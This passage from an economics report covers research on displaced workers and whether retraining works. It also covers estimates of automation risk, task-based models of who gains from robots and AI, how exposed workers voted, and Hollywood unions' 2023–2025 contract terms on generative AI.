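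These studies contain little about people at the start of their careers. *Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adults* (2003) suggests that researchers had assumed young workers had less to lose because they had spent less time building skills and seniority at one firm. This gap matters for AI because someone a bank would once have hired, but now would not, has no old wage to compare with a new one and does not appear in any study of layoffs.

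### Whether retraining works

Jacobson and colleagues also calculated how much training would be needed to make up the loss. If training returned 12 per cent of its cost every year, a high rate for education, raising pay by $6,000 a year would require spending $50,000 per worker, including the wages given up while studying. That is about the cost of two years of full-time college. Typical programmes lasted a few months and cost a few thousand dollars, so even very good ones would have closed only a small part of the gap.

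The largest randomised test covered the job centres funded by the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers led by the policy research firm Mathematica randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three groups. The first group could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get help from staff, including career advice and skills assessments. The third could use all of these services and apply for government-funded training.

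Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports that the group offered training earned no more over the next thirty months than the group offered only staff help. This was a weak test of training, because many people in the staff-help group paid for courses themselves or found other funding. Half of the group offered training took a course, but so did 41 per cent of the staff-help group. With a gap of nine percentage points, a course that raised a trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter would raise the group's average by only $90. Only about two in five people who trained for a particular occupation found work in it, which was another reason to doubt the courses.

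Staff help raised earnings by 20 per cent according to surveys, or 7 per cent according to official records. Either is a surprisingly large gain from an average of 27 extra minutes with an adviser, plus some workshops and assessments. The lower figure looks more reliable because the records covered everyone in the study and did not depend on memory. But most people in the study were not much like the Pennsylvania workers. About a quarter had not held a job in the previous five years.

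Trade Adjustment Assistance was closer to a programme for people who had lost good jobs. Congress created it in 1962 for workers hurt by imports, and it later paid for two or more years of courses and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Two major evaluations reached opposite conclusions.

*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarises a comparison of participants with similar unemployed people who were not eligible. Participants spent much of the first two years in class and earned much less than the comparison group. By the fourth year they earned about the same as that group or $3,300 less, depending on who was included in it. Their total income over the four years was lower, even counting the extra benefits. To come out ahead, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group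 from then until retirement.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) studied groups of workers who applied to the Labor Department for retraining assistance. Each application was assigned to an investigator, and some investigators approved many more than others, so similar groups from the same industry could get different decisions by luck. Using census records on about 300,000 workers over twenty years, Hyman estimated that people who got the assistance gave up about $10,000 in pay while training, but after ten years had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, most clearly in states where courses were short, and Hyman suspects that the skills had gone out of date.

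The two results conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the earlier evaluation finished their courses in the middle of the 2008 recession, while many in the comparison group had returned to work before it began. Four years was also too short to see much of the benefit. Hyman's method deals better with the possibility that people who seek training differ from those who do not, but its results apply most directly to borderline cases, where the decision depended on which investigator handled the case. Those results suggest that a long, well-funded programme can pay for itself, but not that it fully makes up for workers' losses. The average gain of $5,000 a year is roughly a third of the Pennsylvania loss in 2018 prices.

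Paying people to take a lower-paid job may work as well as retraining them. In 1993, Jacobson and colleagues proposed that the government replace part of the difference between a displaced worker's old and new pay. Congress later offered similar payments, up to $10,000, to older workers who had lost jobs to trade. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes a study that compared people just above and just below the qualifying age of 50. The payments raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 per cent in the first two years and raised earnings by $18,000 over four years. They also brought in more revenue than they cost.

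Some of the best results from training have come from courses designed with employers for particular jobs. *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (Maguire et al., 2010) describes a trial that assigned 1,286 applicants by lottery either to one of three such programmes, in Milwaukee, Boston and New York, or to a control group. Applicants given a place could train for jobs such as computer technician or medical biller. Over two years they earned about $4,500 (18 per cent) more than the control group, with most of the gain in the second year, after the courses had ended.

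The programmes turned away applicants who seemed unlikely to finish, and they served low-income people rather than long-time workers from large firms. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) examined similar trials and traced the gains largely to people getting into better-paying industries and occupations. A small programme can move its graduates into better jobs without changing how many good jobs there are.

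That limit matters when many people need help at once. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested it in 235 French labour markets by varying the share of young, educated job seekers who got help finding work. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain came at the expense of similar job seekers who got none, especially where jobs were scarce. Such losses make a programme look more effective in an ordinary trial, because they lower the control group's results. Training might do better, since the French programme taught no new skills. But if AI removed many jobs at once, results from small trials in normal times would probably be too optimistic.

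### Retraining people whose work AI can do

The first large study of retraining for workers exposed to AI, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), has encouraging results. It examined government-funded training in the United States from 2012 to 2024, scored each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could perform, and compared trainees with similar job seekers who received only job-search help. For people coming from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. The most common of these occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview about the study in the Harvard Gazette (2025).

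Most of the gain came from moving to work that AI was less able to do. Hyman and colleagues estimated in the first version of the study that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 per cent less than those who took more general training. Kathryn Sullivan had already spent years teaching her bank's chatbot. On this evidence, someone in her position would on average have done better to train for different work than for more work with AI.

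The gain of $12,000 a year calls for some caution because it is far larger than the randomised trials found. People who choose a course may also be more determined than those who do not, even when their records look alike. The first version also attributed the gains to the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. Moving to less exposed work is a good plan as long as that work has vacancies and is not automated too.

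Many of the workers most exposed to AI are also well placed to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, published in 2026, scores occupations on characteristics that help people do so. Of the 34.7 million most exposed workers, 23.9 million were in occupations that scored above the median, and only 3.3 million combined high exposure with little capacity to adapt. The index is useful for deciding whom to help first, but it ranks workers against one another, so it cannot show how they would fare if millions were looking for work at the same time. A programmer with savings and a degree can change jobs more easily than a clerk, but has fewer jobs to move to if AI is also doing the work in similar occupations.

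### How many jobs machines could take

Automation anxiety is the fear of being replaced by machines, and the term also covers writing that studies or tries to calm that fear. Daniel Akst's 2013 essay "Automation Anxiety," in *The Wilson Quarterly*, looked at the automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s for lessons for a generation worried about robots. The mass unemployment people had feared then did not happen, and this became the usual argument against the new scare.

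Mokyr and colleagues identified three historical worries about technology: that machines would take people's jobs, that industrial work would degrade workers, and that invention would run out and leave people no richer. The second worry has changed more than the first. Critics of the early factories thought repetitive labour made people less human, while many now worry about what would happen to people with no work at all. The first and third worries conflict, since an economy that has run out of new ideas is unlikely to replace many workers, yet both were common after the 2008 recession.

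The debate then centred on a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. *The Future of Employment* estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". With help from machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne used official job descriptions to judge whether computers could do all the tasks of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations. The model used each job's need for dexterity, creativity and social skill, which they saw as the main obstacles to automation. They classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 70 per cent.

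Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do and did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost, but many people who repeated their figure left this out. Their method also treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) instead used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had put bookkeeping clerks at 98 per cent risk, but only about a quarter of these clerks worked without colleagues or face-to-face contact. Once the estimate allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) covered 32 countries and found 14 per cent of jobs at high risk, with another 32 per cent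 likely to change substantially.

The lower estimates measured the technology of their time better, but they are now out of date. They were based on the assumption that dealing with people protects a job from automation, and generative AI has improved fastest at writing and conversation. They also leave out the fall in pay that Arnoud found among workers who keep their jobs under the threat of automation.

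In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the MIT economist David Autor offered an explanation of why earlier forecasts had failed. He argued that most jobs combine several kinds of task. When a machine takes over some of them, the others can become more valuable, and if the product gets cheaper, people may buy more of it. The number of cash machines in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet banks employed slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches were cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards.

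Tellers' jobs have become scarcer since 2010, as customers moved to phones and websites, so the reprieve was temporary. The argument also depends on people keeping an advantage in some of the remaining tasks. Autor thought they would, because much of what people know how to do is hard to put into rules. Systems that learn from examples do not need those rules, a possibility Autor took seriously but doubted would go far soon. If machines ever did make human labour unnecessary, he wrote, the problem would be deciding who owned the resulting wealth and how to share it. He made this point only briefly, in a 2015 article about why machines had not made labour unnecessary. Economists later built formal models of which tasks go to machines and who gains.

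### What workers said they feared

Americans worried about more than losing their own jobs to automation. The Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 American adults in 2017 for *Automation in Everyday Life*. It found that 30 per cent of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would replace their own job in their lifetime, but 72 per cent of adults were worried about a future in which machines could do many human jobs. About three quarters expected inequality to become much worse, and 64 per cent thought people would struggle to find things to do with their lives. Fifty-eight per cent wanted limits on how many jobs a business could automate, even if machines were better and cheaper. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for looking after displaced workers.

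Being replaced by a machine also feels different from being replaced by a person. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni asked people to imagine both. Most preferred that a human take over when another worker lost a job, but the preference reversed when they thought about their own job. Being replaced by a machine hurt their self-worth less, because they did not compare themselves with it as they would with a colleague, but they saw it as a greater threat to their economic future. The situations were imagined, but the reactions suggest that someone replaced by a machine may need less reassurance and more practical help.

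How people explain their unemployment depends partly on the institutions around them. For *Flawed System/Flawed Self* (2013), the sociologist Ofer Sharone interviewed unemployed white-collar workers in the United States and Israel. American job seekers learned from coaches and support groups to present themselves as a good personal fit, and tended to conclude that something was wrong with them when employers rejected them. Israeli employers relied more on tests and formal requirements, and rejected applicants were more likely to blame the system. People who treat job loss as a problem of individual adaptation take this distress seriously, but their advice can make it worse. If finding work depends on improving yourself, failing to find it looks like your own fault, even when there are too few jobs.

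### Help that comes after the decision

All the programmes in this research begin after an employer has decided to cut jobs. By the 1970s, American unions were calling Trade Adjustment Assistance "burial insurance" for this reason. Leibenluft thinks better of the programme than they did, but still objects when company leaders treat displacement by AI as inevitable and leave it to workers to "retool". Employers choose whether to buy systems that replace staff or help them, and governments influence that choice through taxes. A study of retraining need not examine either decision, so readers can easily get the impression that no decision was made.

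The assistance also served the people making the decision. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that its costs exceeded its benefits, but added that this would change if it made free-trade policies even modestly easier to pass. By that reasoning, part of the programme's value lay in reducing opposition from the workers it compensated. Leibenluft cites some evidence that it could do so. Research on the 2004 election found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more where officials had refused more applications for assistance.

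Compensating people for a change that makes the country richer is reasonable, provided they receive the compensation. In the programme's first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications. Imports from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. A separate fund for places that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada received less than $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out. Congress let the main programme lapse in 2022.

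Leibenluft argues that politicians also used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses, and that people who have already lost their jobs are badly placed to object. They no longer share a workplace and cannot strike.

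## 2017–2024: economists trace who gains from automation

Studies of layoffs and retraining measured what displaced workers lost, but not who gained. From about 2017, economists paid more attention to both the losses and the gains, asking how employers, owners and the remaining workers divide the savings from a machine, and whether those savings are always large.

### A model built from tasks

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, developed the most influential model. It divides production into tasks, and employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Many older models instead assumed that technology makes workers more productive, which usually raises wages.

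When a machine takes over a task, workers lose the pay for it, which is the displacement effect. But if the machine is cheaper, prices fall, people can buy more, and employers need more labour for the tasks machines cannot do. This is the productivity effect. Over time, people may also find new tasks that humans do better, such as maintaining the machines or designing new products. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

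Suppose an economy produces 1,000 from ten tasks, each earning an equal share. People do eight of the tasks, so wages come to 800. Machines then take over two of those eight.

| | Tasks done by people | Total output | Labour share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 10 | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Machines slightly better than people | 6 of 10 | 1,050 | 60% | 630 |
| Machines much better than people | 6 of 10 | 1,400 | 60% | 840 |
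| Slightly better machines, two new human tasks | 8 of 12 | 1,050 | 67% | 700 |

If output stayed the same, wages would fall by 200. The slightly better machines raise output by 5 per cent, which restores only 30 of that. Income from machines rises from 200 to 420, although some of that pays for building them. Output would have to grow by a third for total wages to recover. The much better machines raise it by more than that, so workers earn more in total from a smaller share. In the last row, new tasks restore 70 of the lost wages.

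Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like those in the second row "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout tills and automated phone lines. If two machines replace the same workers, the less productive one harms them more because it creates less demand for labour elsewhere. The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot performed worse than a so-so technology, leaving team leaders to answer phones.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used this model to interpret US industry data. They estimated that in the four decades after 1947, displacement reduced demand for labour by about 0.5 per cent a year, and new tasks offset nearly all of that loss. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.7 per cent a year, while the offset from new tasks fell to about 0.35 per cent. In an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2020), Acemoglu added that the new tasks of the 1960s to 1980s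 had often benefited low-skill workers, whereas later ones came more slowly and mainly benefited high-skill workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from falls in an industry's labour share that price changes could not explain, rather than by observing machines take over tasks. Employers can also lower that share by breaking a union, so some of the decline this method attributes to automation may reflect workers' loss of bargaining power.

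### What robots did to local jobs and pay

Industrial robots are easier to count than software. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 US local labour markets, each an area within which people commute. They measured each area's exposure to robots by combining the growth of robots in each industry with that industry's earlier share of local employment. American firms might have bought robots because of local problems that also affected jobs, such as bad labour relations, so the study used robot adoption in five European countries to predict which American industries would adopt robots.

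Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of local people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to places with no exposure. The fall in employment was equivalent to about six jobs per robot. Shops, builders and personal services also cut jobs, because people who had lost factory wages spent less.

The national loss was smaller than the local loss because people elsewhere got cheaper goods and some of the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to estimate that the country lost 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs, while wages fell by 0.42 per cent and income from capital rose by 1.87 per cent. The capital income figure is the most relevant to who gained, but it is a model estimate rather than a record of what owners earned.

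The places most exposed to robots had followed similar trends to other places between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that robots simply arrived where jobs were already disappearing. Investment in computers and other equipment did not have a similar negative effect. The results could partly reflect other problems in car-making towns, because car makers owned 38 per cent of the robots and car employment accounted for two thirds of the difference in exposure between places. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they looked separately at robots in other industries, though those estimates were less precise.

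Other studies were more encouraging. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries across several countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced employment among low-skill workers. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany, new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost, and many factory workers stayed at the same plant and took on different tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves estimated that imports from China reduced local employment in American factory towns about two and a half times as much as robots did.

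### Why employers automate good jobs

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employers have most reason to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. High pay that reflects high productivity gives employers no such reason, because a machine would have to match that productivity too.

In the earlier bargaining example, a worker earned 70 and had an outside option of 40. If a machine became available for 60, the wage would fall to 50 and the worker would stay. But suppose a union contract, a licensing rule or a firm's policy of paying well to get good work keeps the wage at 70. The employer then buys the machine and saves 10, while the worker moves to a job at 40 and loses 30. Together they are 20 worse off, because the machine costs 60 and the worker's time was worth only 40 in its next best use.

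Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "rent dissipation" for this loss of wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. To test for it, they divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. They estimated the share of tasks each group lost between 1980 and 2016 from how many of its members did routine work in industries that adopted robots, specialised machinery and software. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks. If one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average wage tended to fall by about 20 per cent relative to the other's.

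Wage losses within groups suggested that automation had taken the better jobs first. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, wages fell by about 16 per cent among its lower-paid members, but by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The fall was small again at the very top, possibly because machines could not do some of the best-paid jobs. Exposed workers had also moved out of industries and occupations where people seldom quit, or where laid-off workers took large pay cuts, both signs that a job pays a rent. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

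The paper's main estimates show how much difference the lost rents make.

| Estimated effect of automation, US, 1980–2016 | Leaving out lost rents | Including lost rents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rise in wage inequality between groups | 42% | 52% |
| Average real wage | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| Real wage, men without a degree | −2.4% | −8% |
| Real wage, women without a degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Productivity | +3% | +0.3% |

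Productivity here means output relative to all the labour and capital used. In the main estimate, the lost rents cancelled 90 per cent of the productivity gain. If the automated jobs had paid only 20 per cent above the workers' alternatives, the lost rents would have cancelled 60 per cent. Even then, automation would have raised American productivity by only 1.3 per cent in 36 years.

The productivity figures rest on an assumption that automating a task cut its cost by 30 per cent. If machines saved more than that, lost rents cancelled a smaller part of the gain. Rents are also hard to separate from extra pay for unpleasant work. When Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for this with a 1977 survey of job quality, the estimated rents fell from 37 to 28 per cent. The survey was already old when most of these machines arrived, but bad working conditions are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

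### The case against blaming technology

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) work at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to unions. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they argue that American wages have lagged behind productivity since 1979 because of government policy, and that economists have been wrong to blame technology. In their account, Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, the law failed to protect workers who tried to form unions, and policymakers tolerated high unemployment for long periods. Blaming technology, they say, gives the people behind these decisions an "alibi".

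Their strongest evidence is about timing. If technology had been replacing workers unusually fast, output per hour should have grown quickly, but it grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. Workers should also have been changing occupations more than before. About 13 per cent of US employment shifted between occupations in each of the 1940s and 1970s, but only about 6 per cent did in the 2000s. In the late 1990s, by contrast, productivity growth sped up as businesses adopted the internet, yet low unemployment gave most workers healthy pay rises.

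Bivens and Zipperer also point out that other rich countries had access to the same technology. After 2000, the employment rate of people with a high-school education but no degree fell sharply in the United States but rose in Germany and Britain.

Bivens and Zipperer illustrate their case with a monitoring device in lorries. Trucking companies first installed it to check that drivers were taking the rest breaks the law required, and later used it to avoid paying for time when the lorry was not moving. Drivers could have used the same records to prove that they had waited for hours at a port and should be paid for them. Bivens and Zipperer blame the loss of union power in trucking since the 1970s for the device being used to withhold pay rather than to claim it. They think the Teamsters, the drivers' union, could have kept the device out altogether in the 1950s.

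Bivens and Zipperer oppose building labour policy around AI. In the mid-2010s, some employers used software that rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months. Banning it might have got one of these applicants a job, but another unemployed person would have missed out, because there were too few jobs. They would rather the government spend more when demand is weak, improve unemployment benefits and make it easier to join a union. They support contract terms on AI in individual workplaces, but think national lawmakers can do little about its use there.

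A 2018 study by David Autor and Anna Salomons found that when productivity in an industry rises by 1 per cent, employment there falls by about 0.1 per cent, but industries that sell to its workers or buy its cheaper products hire more than enough people to make up for this. They also found that workers' share of the industry's income fell, and that other industries did not make up for that loss. The study is good evidence against mass unemployment, but it also suggests that technology can reduce workers' share of income while the number of jobs grows.

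### Dominant employers and large firms

Employers have more power over pay when workers have few other employers to choose from. In *Labor Market Concentration*, José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum (2022) used advertisements on a large job website to measure how many employers were hiring in over 8,000 US markets, each covering one occupation in one area. The average market was more concentrated than one with four equal-sized employers. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of concentration was associated with posted wages that were 5 to 17 per cent lower, depending on the method.

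The average makes the problem look more widespread than it is, because many of the most concentrated markets are small. In later work with national data, Azar and colleagues classed 60 per cent of markets as highly concentrated, but only about a fifth of workers were in them. Workers can also change occupation or move, so they have more options than such narrowly defined markets suggest.

Employer concentration explains low wages in some places better than it explains the national trend since 1980. Kevin Rinz, an economist at the US Census Bureau, found that local concentration generally fell between 1976 and 2015. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers's (2020) explanation fits the timing better. They argue that workers lost power as unions shrank and shareholders pressed managers to cut labour costs, so employers could keep more of the income even if they faced as many rivals as before.

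Large firms also lowered the labour share without any employer having to cut pay. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, David Dorn and colleagues studied US industries from 1982. The most productive firms tend to spend a smaller share of revenue on wages, so as they won more of the market, the labour share of the whole industry fell. It fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that the overall labour share in US manufacturing fell from over 60 per cent in 1967 to about 41 per cent in 2012, while the typical factory's share rose slightly.

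This counts equally against the idea that the average employer was squeezing its workers harder and the idea that the average factory was replacing them. The important question is why the large firms grew. They may have made better products, used their size to keep rivals out, or automated first. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020), a study of French manufacturers, supports the last possibility. Firms that bought robots paid a smaller share of their income to labour but hired more people, because they were taking business from competitors. The competitors lost more jobs than the robot buyers added, so a study of only the firms with robots would have given the false impression that robots create jobs overall.

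### Where the explanations conflict

Bivens and Zipperer conflict most clearly with the task model over slow productivity growth. They take it to mean that technology cannot have changed much. In the task model, so-so automation displaces many workers but raises productivity very little, so one would expect slow growth. Their argument works well against its main target, the older theory that computers made graduates far more valuable, but it does not refute the claim that employers automated well-paid jobs for small savings.

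Evidence from the late 1990s is also inconclusive, because low unemployment gave workers more bargaining power while the internet created new tasks for people to do. These two influences are similarly hard to separate in Acemoglu and Johnson's history of nineteenth-century Britain.

The effects of automation and union decline are hard to separate statistically because the same people experienced both. Men without degrees who worked in manufacturing lost routine tasks to machines while their unions were losing members. In an earlier study of wage inequality (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for union decline and still found a strong link between automation and wages. But if employers used machines to weaken unions, or automated more freely once unions were weak, treating union decline as a separate cause underestimates how closely the two are connected.

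Under these explanations, a dominant employer may automate too much. To attract one more worker, it may have to raise pay for all its existing staff, so hiring costs more than the new worker's wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that this discourages hiring and makes a machine look cheaper than it is. Employer power can therefore reduce wages directly and lead to automation that would otherwise be unprofitable.

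The two analyses differ more in what they imply for unions. Bivens and Zipperer want unions to raise wages. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, higher wages also give employers a stronger reason to buy machines. The car workers' 1950 contract with General Motors had this weakness, because it secured yearly raises but left production decisions to management. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention an exception. If a union and an employer bargain efficiently over employment as well as pay, the union can protect its members' wages without making them targets for automation. When generative AI arrived, several American unions tried to bargain over the technology itself.

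Germany provides some support for combining the explanations. Its factories used far more robots per worker than American ones, and German law gives elected works councils a say in how employers reorganise jobs. Robots removed manufacturing jobs there, as the task model predicts, but workers already in those factories could often stay. The works councils may have helped, but strong export demand for German manufacturing could also explain why these workers kept their jobs.

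### How exposed workers voted

Displaced workers, who can no longer strike, can still respond to automation by voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure to robots from personal characteristics such as age and education, the region's mix of jobs before robots spread, and how fast the country adopted them. More exposed voters were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing social status and the effects of globalisation.

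In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found a similar pattern in the United States, where Donald Trump did better in 2016 in local labour markets whose industries had adopted more robots. They calculated that if robot use had not grown further in the years before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so many other influences could also have changed the result, which makes the comparison between places more informative than the claim that robots decided the election.

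Neither study shows that these voters were asking for a larger share of what machines produced. The parties they supported campaigned mainly on immigration, trade and national identity. Some also promised generous pensions, as France's National Front did, so a radical-right vote was not necessarily a vote against redistribution. But Trump's main economic law, the tax act of December 2017, cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent. It also let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which made machines cheaper relative to workers.

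One reason is that voters may not connect lost jobs with redistribution even when they know machines are responsible. For *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation in three survey experiments. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Politicians may find it easier to campaign against immigrants or foreign factories than against machines that also make goods cheaper.

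Exposure to automation can also discourage people from making demands. An earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), found that people more exposed to it were less satisfied with government and democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. Stanig suggested to PsyPost that the decline of unions helps explain why the reaction took a right-wing form. The team had not yet tested this, but it is plausible. A union can connect a member's lost job to an employer's decision and put a specific demand to a political party, while a voter alone has to choose among the programmes on offer.

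Colantone was more optimistic in an article from Bocconi University, arguing that competition from imports can ruin a whole industrial district, but firms that adopt robots are usually successful, so a government can at least tax them to pay for redistribution. But if much of the firms' gain is wages that workers used to receive, there is less new wealth to share than the profits suggest. Governments would be returning money to the people who lost it, and the firms would have good reason to resist.

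### Whether anyone can choose the direction

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, another MIT economist, argue that societies can influence which machines people invent as well as how they share the gains. They reject the belief that wages automatically follow productivity, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". Medieval farmers adopted better mills and ploughs, but landlords and the church took most of the extra output. Acemoglu and Johnson think the people who fund and design technology also choose its direction, guided by their own interests and ideas. AI companies that set out to match human abilities will tend to build replacements for workers. They could instead focus on tools that help a nurse or an electrician handle harder problems.

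The book recommends that governments stop taxing labour more heavily than machinery, fund technology that makes workers more useful, and strengthen unions and other groups that can resist powerful companies. Its main example of a successful change of direction is renewable energy. Public support helped make solar and wind power cheap after decades when most research and investment went into fossil fuels.

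The main reply, which the economics writer Noah Smith made in a review of the book, is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which inventions will help workers. A government can measure how much carbon a power station emits, but it has no similar test for whether a new tool will replace people. Banks went on hiring tellers for decades after cash machines arrived, even though the machines looked like a clear case of replacement. An official who had blocked them in 1975 to protect tellers' jobs would probably have been wrong.

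This is a serious objection to governments picking which inventions to fund. It is weaker against taxing labour and machines equally, because that requires no forecast. It also has little force once a tool exists and an employer is deciding how to use it. The Commonwealth Bank could have given Sullivan's chatbot to its service staff to help them answer customers.

Competition is another obstacle. Ricardo raised it in 1821, warning that discouraging machinery would send capital abroad. The rent-dissipation estimates suggest that a country might lose little output by forgoing some automation, but a firm that did so alone would lose money, because it would pay 70 for work that its rivals get done for 60. Unless a law or an industry-wide contract also binds those rivals, the firm's managers have a strong reason to buy the machine.

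## 2023–2026: unions bargain over generative AI

Hollywood studios negotiate with unions as a group, as do East Coast port employers, so one contract binds most competing firms. Writers, actors and dockworkers can also stop production by striking. Between 2023 and 2026, their unions used that leverage to bargain over how employers could use new technology, as well as over pay.

### The writers' strike

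The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates for film and television writers with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies. ChatGPT had been public for five months when the writers' contract expired in May 2023. Mike Schur, a television writer on the guild's bargaining committee, feared that before the next round of talks in 2026 the studios might say "we don't need you". *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) describes a more immediate worry, that a studio could generate a first draft with AI and hire a writer only to revise it, which pays much less than writing an original script.

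The Writers Guild of America (WGA) asked that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use AI output as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts written under the contract. According to the WGA's comparison of the two sides' positions (2023), the studios rejected these demands and offered yearly meetings about advances in technology. The writers then struck for 148 days. Before the strike ended, the studios' bargaining group, the AMPTP, was offering guarantees that AI would not affect writers' pay or credit.

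WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the final terms, which allow a studio to generate a draft with AI but remove most of the saving. If the studio gives that draft to a writer, it must disclose that the draft is AI-generated and pay and credit the writer as the script's first author. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to.

The guild also wanted studios to hire at least six writers while developing a series and up to twelve once they had ordered it. The AMPTP (2023) called this "a hiring quota" that would force studios to employ writers whether or not they needed them. The studios eventually accepted minimums of three to six writers for most series. These minimums may protect more jobs than the AI terms, because they require studios to hire writers, while the AI terms mostly affect writers' pay.

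The contract did not settle who could train AI on scripts. Fortune (2023) reported that nothing in it stopped studios from training AI on scripts they owned, although the guild kept the right to argue that this was illegal.

### Actors, replicas and synthetics

The screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2023 for nearly four months. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose, though the studios disputed this account. The new contract required studios to get an actor's informed consent before making or using a digital replica, and to pay the actor for the days they would otherwise have worked. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* noted several exceptions to the consent rule. In the union's vote on the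 deal, 22 per cent of voters opposed it.

A digital replica copies a real actor, who can refuse or ask for more money, but a "synthetic" is an AI-generated performer that resembles nobody in particular, so there is no actor who can do either. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract required studios to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic. However, Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* notes that the union could claim only money if a studio broke this rule, and that the rule did not apply to non-human characters.

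The union's 2025 commercials contract, as summarised by DLA Piper (2025), requires an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside a human lead to pay one and a half times an actor's session fee, plus pension and health contributions and any further fees an actor would have earned. This is like raising the price of the AI system above the worker's wage in the bargaining example, though an advertiser might still save money on travel, sets and filming days.

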